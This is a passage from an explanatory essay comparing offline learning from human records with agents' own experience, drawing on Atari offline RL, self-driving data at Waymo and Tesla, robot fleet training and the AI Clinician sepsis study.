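where a is the recorded action, the sum runs over all possible actions a′, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the highest estimate in the sum. If the recorded action has an estimate of 10 and the only alternative has 11, the bracket equals about 1.3. If the alternative has 5, it is below 0.01. Training therefore pushes down an untested action that looks better than the recorded one, and barely touches an action that already looks worse.

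*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) applied this method to 40 Atari games with a single large network. When trained on the first fifth of Agarwal and colleagues' record, where play averaged 51% of human level, the network reached 77.8% of human level. A method that imitated recorded moves, given a target score to aim for, reached 30.6%. On the full record, where play averaged 93.5%, learning from rewards scored 114.1% and imitation scored 111.8%. Learning from rewards therefore had a large advantage over imitation when the recorded play was poor, but only a small one when it was good.

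*Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system in which pessimism remained important. A small version averaged 112% of human level on six games with the penalty and 64% without it. The system also learns to predict how a game will continue, and using these predictions to look ahead raised the largest version's score on 15 games from 50.8% to 78.9%. But when Cheng and colleagues trained the small version partly on imagined play, its score on the six games dropped to 46%. They suspect that prediction errors accumulated from step to step, or that the training method used with the imagined play was too pessimistic. A learned simulator can have the same gaps as its training data, unlike one built on the exact rules of Go.

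Offline learning has improved considerably, but according to *SMAC*, researchers still see errors in value estimates as its main difficulty. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained offline usually suffer a severe drop in performance when they first switch to online training, where they learn from their own actions, because the new data differ from the old.

Pessimism can also limit what an agent learns once it acts. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out that if offline training gives an untested action almost no chance of being chosen, the agent may never try it or learn that it is good. For agents that will keep learning, they propose offline training that keeps uncertain actions available and teaches the agent to revise its choices as results come in. A cautious policy may still be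 preferable where a single bad trial could do serious harm, and Ni and colleagues accept that an adaptive agent can be designed to avoid risk.

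## Self-driving cars: human driving logs against the car's own driving

On a public road, one failed trial can kill someone, so developers have good reason to start from records of how people drive, and they have plenty of them. According to Tesla, people drive its cars by hand for more than 30 billion miles a year in the United States. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million each quarter, according to company data reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, Waymo's cars would take about 150 years to match one year of manual driving by Tesla owners. If a large enough record of human decisions can replace a system's own experience of acting, it should do so in driving.

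### How small errors compound

When a policy copies people, its errors can compound in driving too. A car that steers slightly too far right ends up closer to the kerb than the drivers in the logs usually were, so its next action is likely to be worse.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the policy's average error rate in the situations that the human expert visits. If J(π) is the expected total cost of the policy and J(π*) that of the expert, then

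J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

For an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the extra term is 100² × 0.01, or 100. The total loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee does not rule out a car that drives badly from start to finish. The guarantee describes the worst case, and a policy that recovers quickly from its errors will do much better.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

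1. An expert drives, and the developers train a policy to copy the recorded actions.

2. The policy drives, sometimes sharing control with the expert, and the developers record the situations it reaches.

3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.

4. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the best of these policies satisfies

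J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate in situations that the policies reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. If u is 1, the main term is 1 × 100 × 0.01, or 1, compared with 100 for plain imitation. But if even the expert could not recover from the mistake, u could be as large as T, and the improvement would disappear.

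DAgger's learner has to act, but it doesn't need a reward or a record of outcomes, because the expert supplies the correct actions. Ross and colleagues tried it on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where a bad early policy couldn't do any damage. On a street, somebody has to be ready to take over from the car, as people do when they correct robots at work.

### When imitation does not degrade

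Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can avoid this growth in error under certain conditions. They analysed a standard form of training that penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action, and considered each run as a whole. If the imitator has a 1% chance of departing from the expert at least once during a run, it loses on average at most 1% of the largest total reward a run can earn, whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000.

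They then proved a limit on the expected loss of reward. It is at most

8R log(2N/δ) / n,

where n is the number of complete demonstrations, N is the number of policies that training could choose between, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidate policies and a δ of 1%, about 15,300 demonstrations would keep the loss below 1% of R. The length of the run does not appear in the formula.

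The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do, or N will grow with the length of the run. R must stay fixed too. If each step can add its own reward, R grows with the length of the run and so does the loss, though only in proportion to the length, not its square. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on this result. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse on longer runs.

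This result is compatible with the earlier one, because Ross and Bagnell start from the error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues start from the chance of any departure during a run. But real driving fits the conditions poorly. Two people may handle the same junction differently, and a driver may respond to a pedestrian's glance that the car's sensors miss, so no policy using those sensors can match the driver exactly. Foster and colleagues accept that interaction probably helps in practice, for reasons that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to show.

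### Thirty million examples at Waymo

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) had already tried plain imitation on a large scale at Waymo. In *ChauffeurNet*, they trained a network on about 30 million examples of expert driving, equivalent to about 60 days of driving. A separate system turned the sensor data into a simple view from above, with other road users drawn as boxes, so the network only had to plan a path. The network could stop at signs and follow lanes, but it sometimes got stuck behind a parked car or hit it.

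The network could also learn a misleading shortcut from imitation. People slow down before they reach a stop sign, so a network that receives the car's recent motion can learn to brake only when the car is already slowing down. Such a network never starts braking when it drives by itself. To prevent this, the researchers hid the past motion in half of the training examples.

Their main remedy was to synthesise mistakes. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve that led back to the original path. Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles, so the researchers added training penalties for both. For a random half of the examples, they switched off the imitation objective to give these penalties more influence.

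Bansal and colleagues then started the simulated car out of position before a bend in 20 different ways. The full version recovered all 20 times and the plain imitator never did. In 20 tests with a parked car, the full version collided in 10%, while the others collided in about half. The full version later drove a real car, handling turns, stop signs and traffic lights.

The researchers did all this without reinforcement learning and without running a poor policy on the road. Developers can therefore get some experience of mistakes from human logs alone, if they know which mistakes to add and what a good recovery looks like. Bansal and colleagues expected this approach to be inadequate for merging and other situations where drivers respond to one another, and thought these would need exploration in a simulator.

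They also found that the plain imitator predicted human drivers' paths more accurately than the full version did but drove much worse, so agreement with people was a poor measure of skill, as it was in Go.

### Adding rewards to imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They divided the record into ten-second segments and let policies drive through them in a simulator. The combined method maximises

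expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the human action,

where λ sets the weight on copying people. The reward was a set of penalties for coming within a metre of another road user or the edge of the road. In common situations the policy could follow the human examples, and in unusual ones the penalties still told it what to avoid.

The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the segments. A failure is a segment in which the car collided or left the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

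| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the method that combined imitation with rewards failed 38% less often than the better imitation method, which had also practised in the simulator, and 55% less often than plain imitation. Across all segments, it did slightly worse than imitation with practice. Rewards helped most where human examples were scarce, which supports the argument that a large volume of human driving logs still leaves gaps.

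Part of the improvement may come from caution, since the combined policy covered only 88% of the distance the human drivers did. The reward did not include progress, so the car could avoid penalties by holding back. Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress made the car drive much farther without a major loss of safety.

Another weakness of the simulator was that other cars and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements whatever the policy did. In 15 of the 40 failures that the researchers examined for the combined method, the car left the recorded path and another road user ran into it, where a real driver might have braked.

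### Waymo's two loops

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, describes how the company now trains its driving policy. In an "inner loop", the policy learns in simulation from rewards and penalties. An "outer loop" uses records of trips on real roads. An AI system called the Critic searches these records for poor driving, and the company generates better alternatives and trains the policy on them. Waymo then tests the new version in the simulator and releases it only after a safety review.

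The cars are acting systems, since Waymo approves each release of the software but nobody approves each turn or lane change. Trips on the road show where the current policy drives badly, and most of the trial and error takes place in simulation. Waymo does not describe the cars as trying risky manoeuvres with passengers aboard to see what happens.

Waymo used to rely heavily on manual driving data, but says its driverless miles now far outnumber its manually driven ones. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, argues that nothing can substitute for driverless miles, because human supervisors and simulators may hide situations that a car must handle by itself. It also says that simulated traffic must react to the car, which addresses the weakness in the 2022 experiment.

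These are company claims, and neither post compares a policy trained on the driverless miles with one trained without them. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driking* points out that Waymo's argument also suits a company with a large head start. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports an independent finding by the American insurers' research institute that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, over 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. But that result reflects Waymo's sensors, maps and software as well as its training data.

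### What Tesla learns from its customers

Tesla has instead collected most of its data from cars it has sold. When a customer drives manually, the log records what the driver did and what happened next, but not what Tesla's software would have done.

Tesla can add that information by running the software in the background while a person drives. *Tesla's new Autopilot will run in 'shadow mode'* (2016) describes an early plan to do this and count the software's false positives and false negatives. The newsletter Dynamically Typed describes a later version, in which Tesla installs a model that makes predictions without controlling the car. Tesla then looks for errors and adjusts the "triggers" that determine which scenes the cars save. It turns the errors into tests, adds similar scenes to its training data and retrains the model. For one release of its Autopilot software in 2021, Tesla repeated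 this process seven times and built a dataset of one million ten-second videos.

This works well for predictions about other people. If the silent software expects a car in the next lane to cut in, the following seconds show whether it was right. It works less well for the software's own choices. If the software would have braked and the person did not, the log shows only what happened without braking. The passive learner in the Atari experiments had much the same problem, because nobody tried the actions it overrated. Engineers can still use the comparison to find disagreements worth studying.

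Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) controls the car while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. Tesla can see the results of the software's actions, and each takeover marks a possible mistake, though nobody learns whether the car would have recovered without help. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* reports that annual miles rose from about 6 million in 2021 to 4.25 billion in 2025. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that safe driving without supervision might require roughly 10 billion miles. Tesla's cumulative count passed that figure by May 2026, but Carscoops reported that customers' cars still needed an attentive driver.

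Tesla's driverless record is much smaller. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* reports a company total of 3.1 million miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this figure may include supervised driving.

Tesla's early robotaxis were not safe, despite billions of supervised miles. Electrek counted 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles in Austin up to February 2026, and estimated the crash rate at about four times the human average in similar conditions. Tesla reports no injuries in its driverless miles since then, so the service may have improved considerably. Comparing Tesla's results with Waymo's can't show which kind of mileage is more useful for training, because Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps while Tesla depends on cameras.

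### Too few rare events

The most important events, serious crashes, are rare in both human driving logs and the car's own driving. *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* gives Waymo's estimate that human drivers in Phoenix have one crash with a serious injury or death per 10 million miles. The rate for Waymo's cars is one per 100 million miles. At 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would have about two such crashes a year. Even 271 million miles are too few for Waymo to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic.

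Tesla's 30 billion manual miles would include about 3,000 serious crashes a year if its drivers crashed at the same rate as human drivers in Phoenix. The figure is rough because roads differ, but it suggests that human logs can hold far more of the rarest events than a driverless fleet's own record. Many of those crashes would involve tired or distracted people, whose actions a policy should not copy. The crashes would also reveal little about mistakes that only the software makes. The driverless record contains those mistakes, but it grows slowly, and a safer car produces fewer of them per mile.

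Gaps can remain after a great deal of driving. In May 2026, Waymo paused its service on freeways in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites.

### Practice in simulation

*Imitation Is Not Enough* used recorded traffic that could not react to the car. *World Engine* (2026) describes a more realistic way to turn human logs into driving practice. The researchers trained a policy to imitate people, then ran it on about 50,000 recorded scenes and picked out 5,340 in which it crashed or left the road. They rebuilt difficult scenes as realistic 3D simulations, generated new behaviour for the surrounding traffic, and trained the policy in them with reinforcement learning.

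They tested the result on 288 other difficult scenes, each lasting four seconds. The original policy got through 73.7% of them without colliding or leaving the road.

- Further training on common recorded scenes lowered its success rate to 69.6%.

- Further training on recordings of rare scenes left it almost unchanged, at 73.4%.

- Practice in simulated versions of the rare scenes raised it to 78.0%, and varying the other drivers' behaviour raised it to 88.9%.

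The policy that had practised also beat one trained on more than twice as many human examples. Extrapolating from the trend, the researchers estimated that imitation alone would need roughly ten times as much data to match it, though this is uncertain because it goes well beyond the amounts they tested. The failure of training on the rare recordings is stronger evidence, because it shows that the policy needed to try its own actions in those scenes, not just see more examples of them.

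The researchers applied the same method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, which had already trained on 80,000 hours of human driving. In 643 simulated tests where another vehicle cut in, collisions fell by 45.5%. The new version then drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai without an intervention. The old version needed one, but over so short a distance that difference could easily be chance.

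Tesla also trains in simulation. KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025) reports on a talk in which Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, gave simulation a central place. In his notes, the Tesla watcher Sawyer Merritt describes a learned simulator that generates video for eight cameras at once and lets engineers add a pedestrian or replay a past failure.

Simulation lets a company get much of the benefit of acting without first running a driverless fleet, and *World Engine* comes with code that anyone can use. But its method finds only failures that begin in recorded scenes, so it cannot prepare a car for a kind of event that no car has recorded. The simulated images also become less accurate as the car moves away from the recorded path, and the traffic model is weaker for pedestrians and cyclists. A company with more miles on the road will have more starting points for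 its simulations and more chances to find where they are wrong.

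## Robot fleets: human corrections against the robots' own attempts

Car makers can record billions of miles of manual driving, but robot developers have far fewer records of people operating robot arms. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review of robot learning, the largest shared collections hold about a million attempts at tasks. Videos of people doing similar work are plentiful, but they do not record the movements a robot would have to make. But a robot arm that drops a phone charger seldom hurts anyone, so developers can let it practise in the real world.

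In October 2026, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI reported in *Learning from Fleet Experience* on a fleet of up to 96 robots that practised in this way. They trained the two-armed robots to arrange flowers, fold T-shirts, connect a phone charger, assemble a stool and pack a phone box. The robots first copied people, then learned from people's corrections, and finally from their own attempts.

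### From demonstrations to the robots' own successes

The researchers began with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained a separate copy for each task, in three stages.

1. People operated the robots by remote control, and the policy learned to copy their movements.

2. The robots worked by themselves while people watched. A person took over when a robot needed correcting and later handed back control. The policy learned to copy the person's movements, except for the first moments after each takeover, when operators might hesitate.

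3. The robots worked without corrections. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene, and the policy learned to copy the robots' own movements from the successful attempts.

Researchers call the corrections "human-gated", because the person decides when to step in. The method is a variant of DAgger.

The table shows success rates after each stage and the average success rate of six people who operated the robots by remote control. The results for the last stage are from the largest fleet used for each task.

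| Task | Copying | Corrections | Own successes | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Phone charging | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Phone packaging | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

Phone packaging has ten steps, and an attempt succeeds only if the robot completes them all. If every step were equally reliable, a 1.7% success rate would mean that the robot got each step right about 66% of the time. By the same calculation, corrections raised the success rate per step to almost 98%, and the robots' own successes raised it to 99.8%.

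Yu and colleagues tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had supplied no training data. Both were the same model as the robots in the fleet, so the policies work on other robots of that model but may not work on different ones. Some of the gains are too small to mean much. With flowers, learning from the robots' own successes added one success in 120 tests.

On average, the policy trained on corrections did almost exactly as well as the human operators, as one might expect from copying people. After learning from the robots' own successes, it beat the operators' average on every task. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* reports that other systems have overtaken their demonstrators within hours of practice on a single task. But the operators varied widely, from one who packed the phone correctly in only 5 of 20 attempts to the best two, who managed 19 of 20, close to the policy's 98.3%. People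 using their own hands would probably do much better.

### Choosing which successes to copy

A policy can improve by copying its own successes. Suppose a robot inserts a plug in two ways and uses each half the time. One works in 90% of attempts and the other in 30%, so the robot succeeds 60% of the time, and three quarters of its successes come from the better way. If the policy copies only the successes, it will use the better way in 75% of attempts, and its success rate will also rise to 75%. Another round would raise it to 84%. The policy cannot learn a third way that the robot never tries.

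A successful attempt may consist mostly of movements the robot already performs well, so the researchers used failures to find the parts most worth practising.

1. When an attempt fails, the program takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It leaves out the last third of a second, which may show only what happened after the mistake.

2. It searches the successful attempts, including those by other robots, for stretches that look similar and have the arms in similar positions. It allows for differences in speed.

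3. It picks the ten closest matches, each from a different attempt, and adds a second of movement before and after each one.

4. It makes training use those movements more often. It never copies the movements from the failed attempt.

For step 4, every short run of movements has a weight w, and the chance of using it in training is proportional to w. After each failure with a match, the program changes the weight to

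0.88w + m,

where m is the fraction of the run that lies inside a matching stretch. New data start with a weight of 0.5. A run that lies wholly inside a match goes up to 1.44, while one outside every match goes down to 0.44, so training becomes about three times as likely to use the first. If the robots stop failing at that point in the task, the extra weight gradually fades.

The improvement depended on this selection. With 16 robots on phone packaging, the full method reached 86.7%. When Yu and colleagues instead sampled the successes evenly, the policy reached 64.2%, below the 79.2% it had started with. Without the extra second on either side of each match, it reached 57.5%. Although the robots had chosen all of these actions themselves and people had labelled the outcomes, training on the data made the policy worse unless the researchers emphasised the right parts.

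### How much the robots' own actions contributed

The largest gain, from 36.3% to 81.0%, came from human corrections. Unlike ordinary logged human decisions, people made these corrections in situations that the robot's own actions had caused. The policy therefore learned to recover from its own mistakes, although people chose the movements it copied.

The last stage added 16.3 percentage points, but it started from a much better policy. The researchers did not try it directly after the copying stage, where it might have failed because the policy had too few successes to learn from. At a success rate of 1.7%, even 10,000 attempts at phone packaging would produce only about 170 successes.

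The amount of data differed too. The researchers had 978 corrected attempts at phone packaging, and the run with 96 robots produced 9,834 new attempts. They did not test what a similar number of further corrections would have achieved. The study shows that a policy can keep improving after people stop correcting it, but not that the robots' own attempts are better training data than the same amount of human correction.

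The fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute outside the lunch break, and operators still had to judge every result and reset every scene. But they no longer had to show the robots what to do, which requires skill and occupies one person per robot.

Requiring people to approve every action would have taken far more work. The policy plans about a second of movement at a time, and a typical attempt at phone packaging lasts about three minutes. Approving each plan would have taken more than a million decisions in one working day. Unlike in Go, removing approval greatly increased how much experience the system could practically gather. People could still watch the robots for safety and judge the finished work.

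### Larger fleets

Yu and colleagues repeated the training with fleets of different sizes, giving each robot the same amount of time to collect data. The table shows the results for two tasks. A dash means they did not test that combination.

| Robots in training | Packaging, corrections | Packaging, own successes | Stool, corrections | Stool, own successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.7% | 79.2% | 63.3% | 81.7% |
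| 1 | 1.7% | – | 1.7% | – |
| 4 | 32.5% | 50.8% | 80.0% | – |
| 8 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 86.7% | 63.3% | 92.5% |
| 32 | – | 92.5% | – | 93.3% |
| 64 | – | 95.0% | – | – |
| 96 | – | 98.3% | – | – |

Small fleets often made the policy worse. Learning from the successes of four robots cut the success rate for phone packaging from 79.2% to 50.8%, and learning from those of two robots cut the rate for phone charging from 60.0% to 40.0%. The researchers suggest that a few robots do not produce enough varied successes to match the many ways an attempt can fail. Corrections from a single robot did even more harm, cutting the success rate for stool assembly from 63.3% to 1.7%, perhaps because the policy adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

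Corrections also stopped helping as the fleet grew. For phone packaging, adding robots beyond eight gained little, and for the stool, the result at 16 robots was no better than before training. One possible reason is that people could not watch and correct so many robots well. But when the researchers combined the corrections from the different fleets, the success rate for phone packaging rose to 79.2%, compared with 67.5% from 16 robots alone, so corrections could still teach the robots more. The researchers never tested corrections with more than 16 robots on any task.

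The robots' own successes continued to help in larger fleets, though the gains from the last increases in fleet size are uncertain. On phone packaging, the results with 64 and 96 robots differ by four successes in 120 tests, which could be chance. The rise in success rate from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96 is much harder to explain by chance.

Real robots also gain experience slowly. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in three days, while the 96 robots made fewer than 10,000 attempts in one day. Thirty faults affected 22 of the robots, but the others carried on, and the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time. The researchers estimate that if the fleet had waited for every robot to finish before each update, it would have made only a third as many attempts.

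### RECAP and learning from bad attempts

The 96-robot method discards the movements from failed attempts, although some of those movements may have been good. The robotics company Physical Intelligence had already developed RECAP, a method for learning from every attempt. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it in *π∗0.6* to train robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes.

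As in the later study, people mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and they sometimes step in to correct the robot. The researchers then train a value function, a network that looks at the current situation and predicts how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. Failed attempts carry a large penalty. From these predictions, the program calculates an "advantage" for each stretch of movement:

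advantage = predicted steps left before − predicted steps left after − steps taken.

Suppose the network predicts 100 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage is +20. If the second prediction is 80 instead, the advantage is −30.

The researchers label each movement "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "negative" otherwise. They always label human corrections positive. The policy trains on all the movements with their labels, so it learns what both good and bad movements look like. When the robot works, the program gives the policy the "positive" label, so the policy produces the kind of movement that had that label in training.

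Compared with the same model trained on demonstrations of the task, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour for making espresso and folding a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Some tests used no human corrections. In one, robots folding T-shirts and shorts made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and successes per hour rose by 50%. In another, the robots had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, they succeeded 97% of the time. These tests are clearer evidence for the value of a robot's own actions than the 96-robot results, because the policy improved on its demonstrations without human corrections.

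Amin and colleagues used corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to help the robot find solutions it would not have tried. They explain that a human taking over disrupts the task, that even experts do not correct consistently, and that corrections do little to improve qualities such as overall speed. A robot's own attempts vary in speed, and the value function can identify the faster ones.

How RECAP uses the data also mattered. When the researchers applied two other reinforcement learning methods to the same laundry data, neither improved much on the policy trained from demonstrations.

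RECAP still depends on people to label results and reset scenes. It also explores little, because new movements come only from randomness in the policy and from human corrections. That is enough when the demonstrations already give the robot a reasonable approach, but it makes the robot less likely to discover a very different one. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) report that developers still usually adapt such models by training them on demonstrations, and that reinforcement learning from robots' work has only recently become practical on a large scale.

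Yu and colleagues compared their method with RECAP, starting both from the same corrected policies. Their method averaged 97.3% over the five tasks, and RECAP averaged 85.8%. But the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better, because they gave RECAP only one round of training and far less new data (458 new attempts for phone packaging).

### Faster updates with SOP

RECAP works in batches. The robots collect data, the researchers retrain the policy offline, and the robots then switch to the new version. The robots may therefore keep repeating a mistake until the end of a batch, even if it was clear from the first few attempts.

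*SOP* (2026), a January study by researchers at AgiBot, describes a system that removes most of this delay. Robots upload each attempt when it ends, a central computer trains the policy continuously, and new versions usually reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. A robot switches to the new version between attempts. Ten robots trained for three hours with one shared policy for restocking shelves, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

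The researchers ran both human-gated corrections and RECAP on this system, and each did better than its slower version. Corrections gave the best results, with success rates of 94%, 96% and 98% on the three kinds of task. Their lead over RECAP was largest in restocking, where the robots handled hundreds of different products and a value function was hard to train. RECAP was also at a disadvantage because its value function stayed fixed while the policy changed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that robots will always learn more from their own attempts than from people's corrections.

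*SOP* also directly compares practice on the robots with more demonstrations. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the success rate of a policy trained on half of the study's demonstration data from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of practice raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Even if four robots took part, as in the study's other small tests, that practice was only about 12 robot-hours. It included human corrections, so the gain shows the value of data from situations that the policy reaches, whether a human or the robot chooses the next movement. Demonstrations still mattered, since policies that started with more of them also finished with higher success rates.

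Updating more often is not always better. Yu and colleagues tested 16 robots on phone packaging, varying only the number of training steps between updates. The policy reached 80.0% with updates every 1,500 steps, 86.7% with updates every 500, and 75.0% with updates every 100. They suggest that very frequent updates leave too little time to gather experience with each version of the policy.

### Whether a large fleet gives a lasting lead

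A company cannot generate this experience with computing power alone, as it can in Go, so the owner of a large fleet may have data that its rivals lack. In *SOP*, one robot needed 173.6 minutes to reach an 80% success rate, two needed 126.5 and four needed 71.7. *SOP* calls this speedup nearly linear, but four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one and used about 65% more robot time in total. After three hours, the success rate was 80.5% with one robot and 92.5% with four.

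A smaller company might therefore catch up by running its robots for longer. Sixteen robots could make as many attempts in six days as 96 make in one. Nobody has tested whether this would work as well. Yu and colleagues gave each robot the same amount of time, so total experience grew with the number of robots. If a large fleet's data is useful because individual robots and workstations differ, extra days with 16 robots would not fully make up for the smaller fleet. The fleet's data may also be less useful to a rival with different robots, since the researchers trained a separate policy for each task and used only one model of robot.

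## Sepsis and bail: learning only from decisions that people made

A robot can drop a phone charger hundreds of times while it learns, but nobody would let a program try random drug doses on critically ill patients, or release defendants at random to see who fails to return to court. For sepsis and bail, developers have little data besides large records of what doctors and judges decided.

Sepsis is an infection that leads to life-threatening organ damage. Doctors treat its effects on circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Too much of either can cause harm. Doctors disagree about the right balance, so hospital records contain many different choices for similar patients, which an offline learner can compare.

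### How the AI Clinician learned doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used such records to build a system that would advise doctors on doses (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals.

1. States. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks, each described by 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program then sorted the blocks into 750 groups of patients in similar condition.

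2. Actions. They divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, the lowest being none. This gave 25 possible combinations for each block.

3. Reward. The program received +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died.

4. Transitions. They counted how often each combination of doses, given in each state, led to each of the other states. They left out any transition that occurred fewer than five times.

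5. Policy. From these counts, the program calculated which doses in each state led to the highest expected reward.

Leaving out rare transitions helps keep the program from overrating untested actions, a mistake the passive Atari agents made. It also limits the AI Clinician to doses that doctors already gave fairly often. Within those limits, its policy differed considerably from normal practice. It used less fluid, and in the test hospitals it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for doctors.

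Komorowski and colleagues could not treat anyone with the new policy, so they estimated its value from the same kind of records. They gave the most weight to patients whose doctors had acted as the AI Clinician would have. On a scale from −100 to 100, this gave a value of 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. They also found that death rates were lowest among patients who had received doses close to those the AI Clinician recommended.

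A rough conversion into death rates shows how large the estimated benefit is. The program discounts rewards by 1% for each four-hour step. The Boston records lasted about 14 steps on average, so survival is worth about 100 × 0.99¹⁴, or 87. If a fraction m of patients die, the average value is

87 × (1 − 2m).

The doctors' 56.9 then corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in the test hospitals. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of 1 to 2%. If the patients who counted most toward the estimate had very short records, that rate could be as high as 8%. Even 8% would halve deaths from sepsis by changing the doses of two familiar treatments, after more than a decade in which every attempt to develop a new one had failed.

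### Few patients match the new policy

Five months before the AI Clinician appeared, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) described how such estimates can go wrong. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained a similar sepsis policy and checked how many patients the policy's estimated value depended on.

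Their test data held 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 of them had received the recommended treatment at every step. Few patients matched because doctors had to agree with the policy for the whole stay. If doctors agree with a policy on 70% of decisions, the chance that they agree on 13 in a row is 0.7¹³, about 1%. The patients who matched also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

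Komorowski and colleagues reduced this problem by having their policy depart from its recommendation 1% of the time, so that a single mismatch did not remove a patient from the estimate. A patient with several mismatches still had very little weight in the estimate.

Selecting matching patients can also produce absurd results. By one estimate that Gottesman and colleagues tried, the best policy was never to give fluids or vasopressors. The patients who matched that policy were those whose doctors had thought they needed neither treatment, and they were healthier to begin with.

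The comparison of death rates by dose has a similar weakness. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between the actual and recommended doses, and deaths were lowest where the gap was zero. But they got much the same curve when they replaced the recommendations with random doses, or with no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and the way the researchers had grouped the doses put most recommendations close to zero on the scale of the plot.

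The recommendations depended heavily on modelling choices. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. Komorowski and colleagues used 750 groups, built 500 versions of their model and chose the one with the best cautious estimate. This tends to favour a lucky version, although they did test their choice on separate hospitals. When they kept the policy fixed and varied their model of the doctors' behaviour, the AI Clinician was clearly ahead in only 66.4% of cases.

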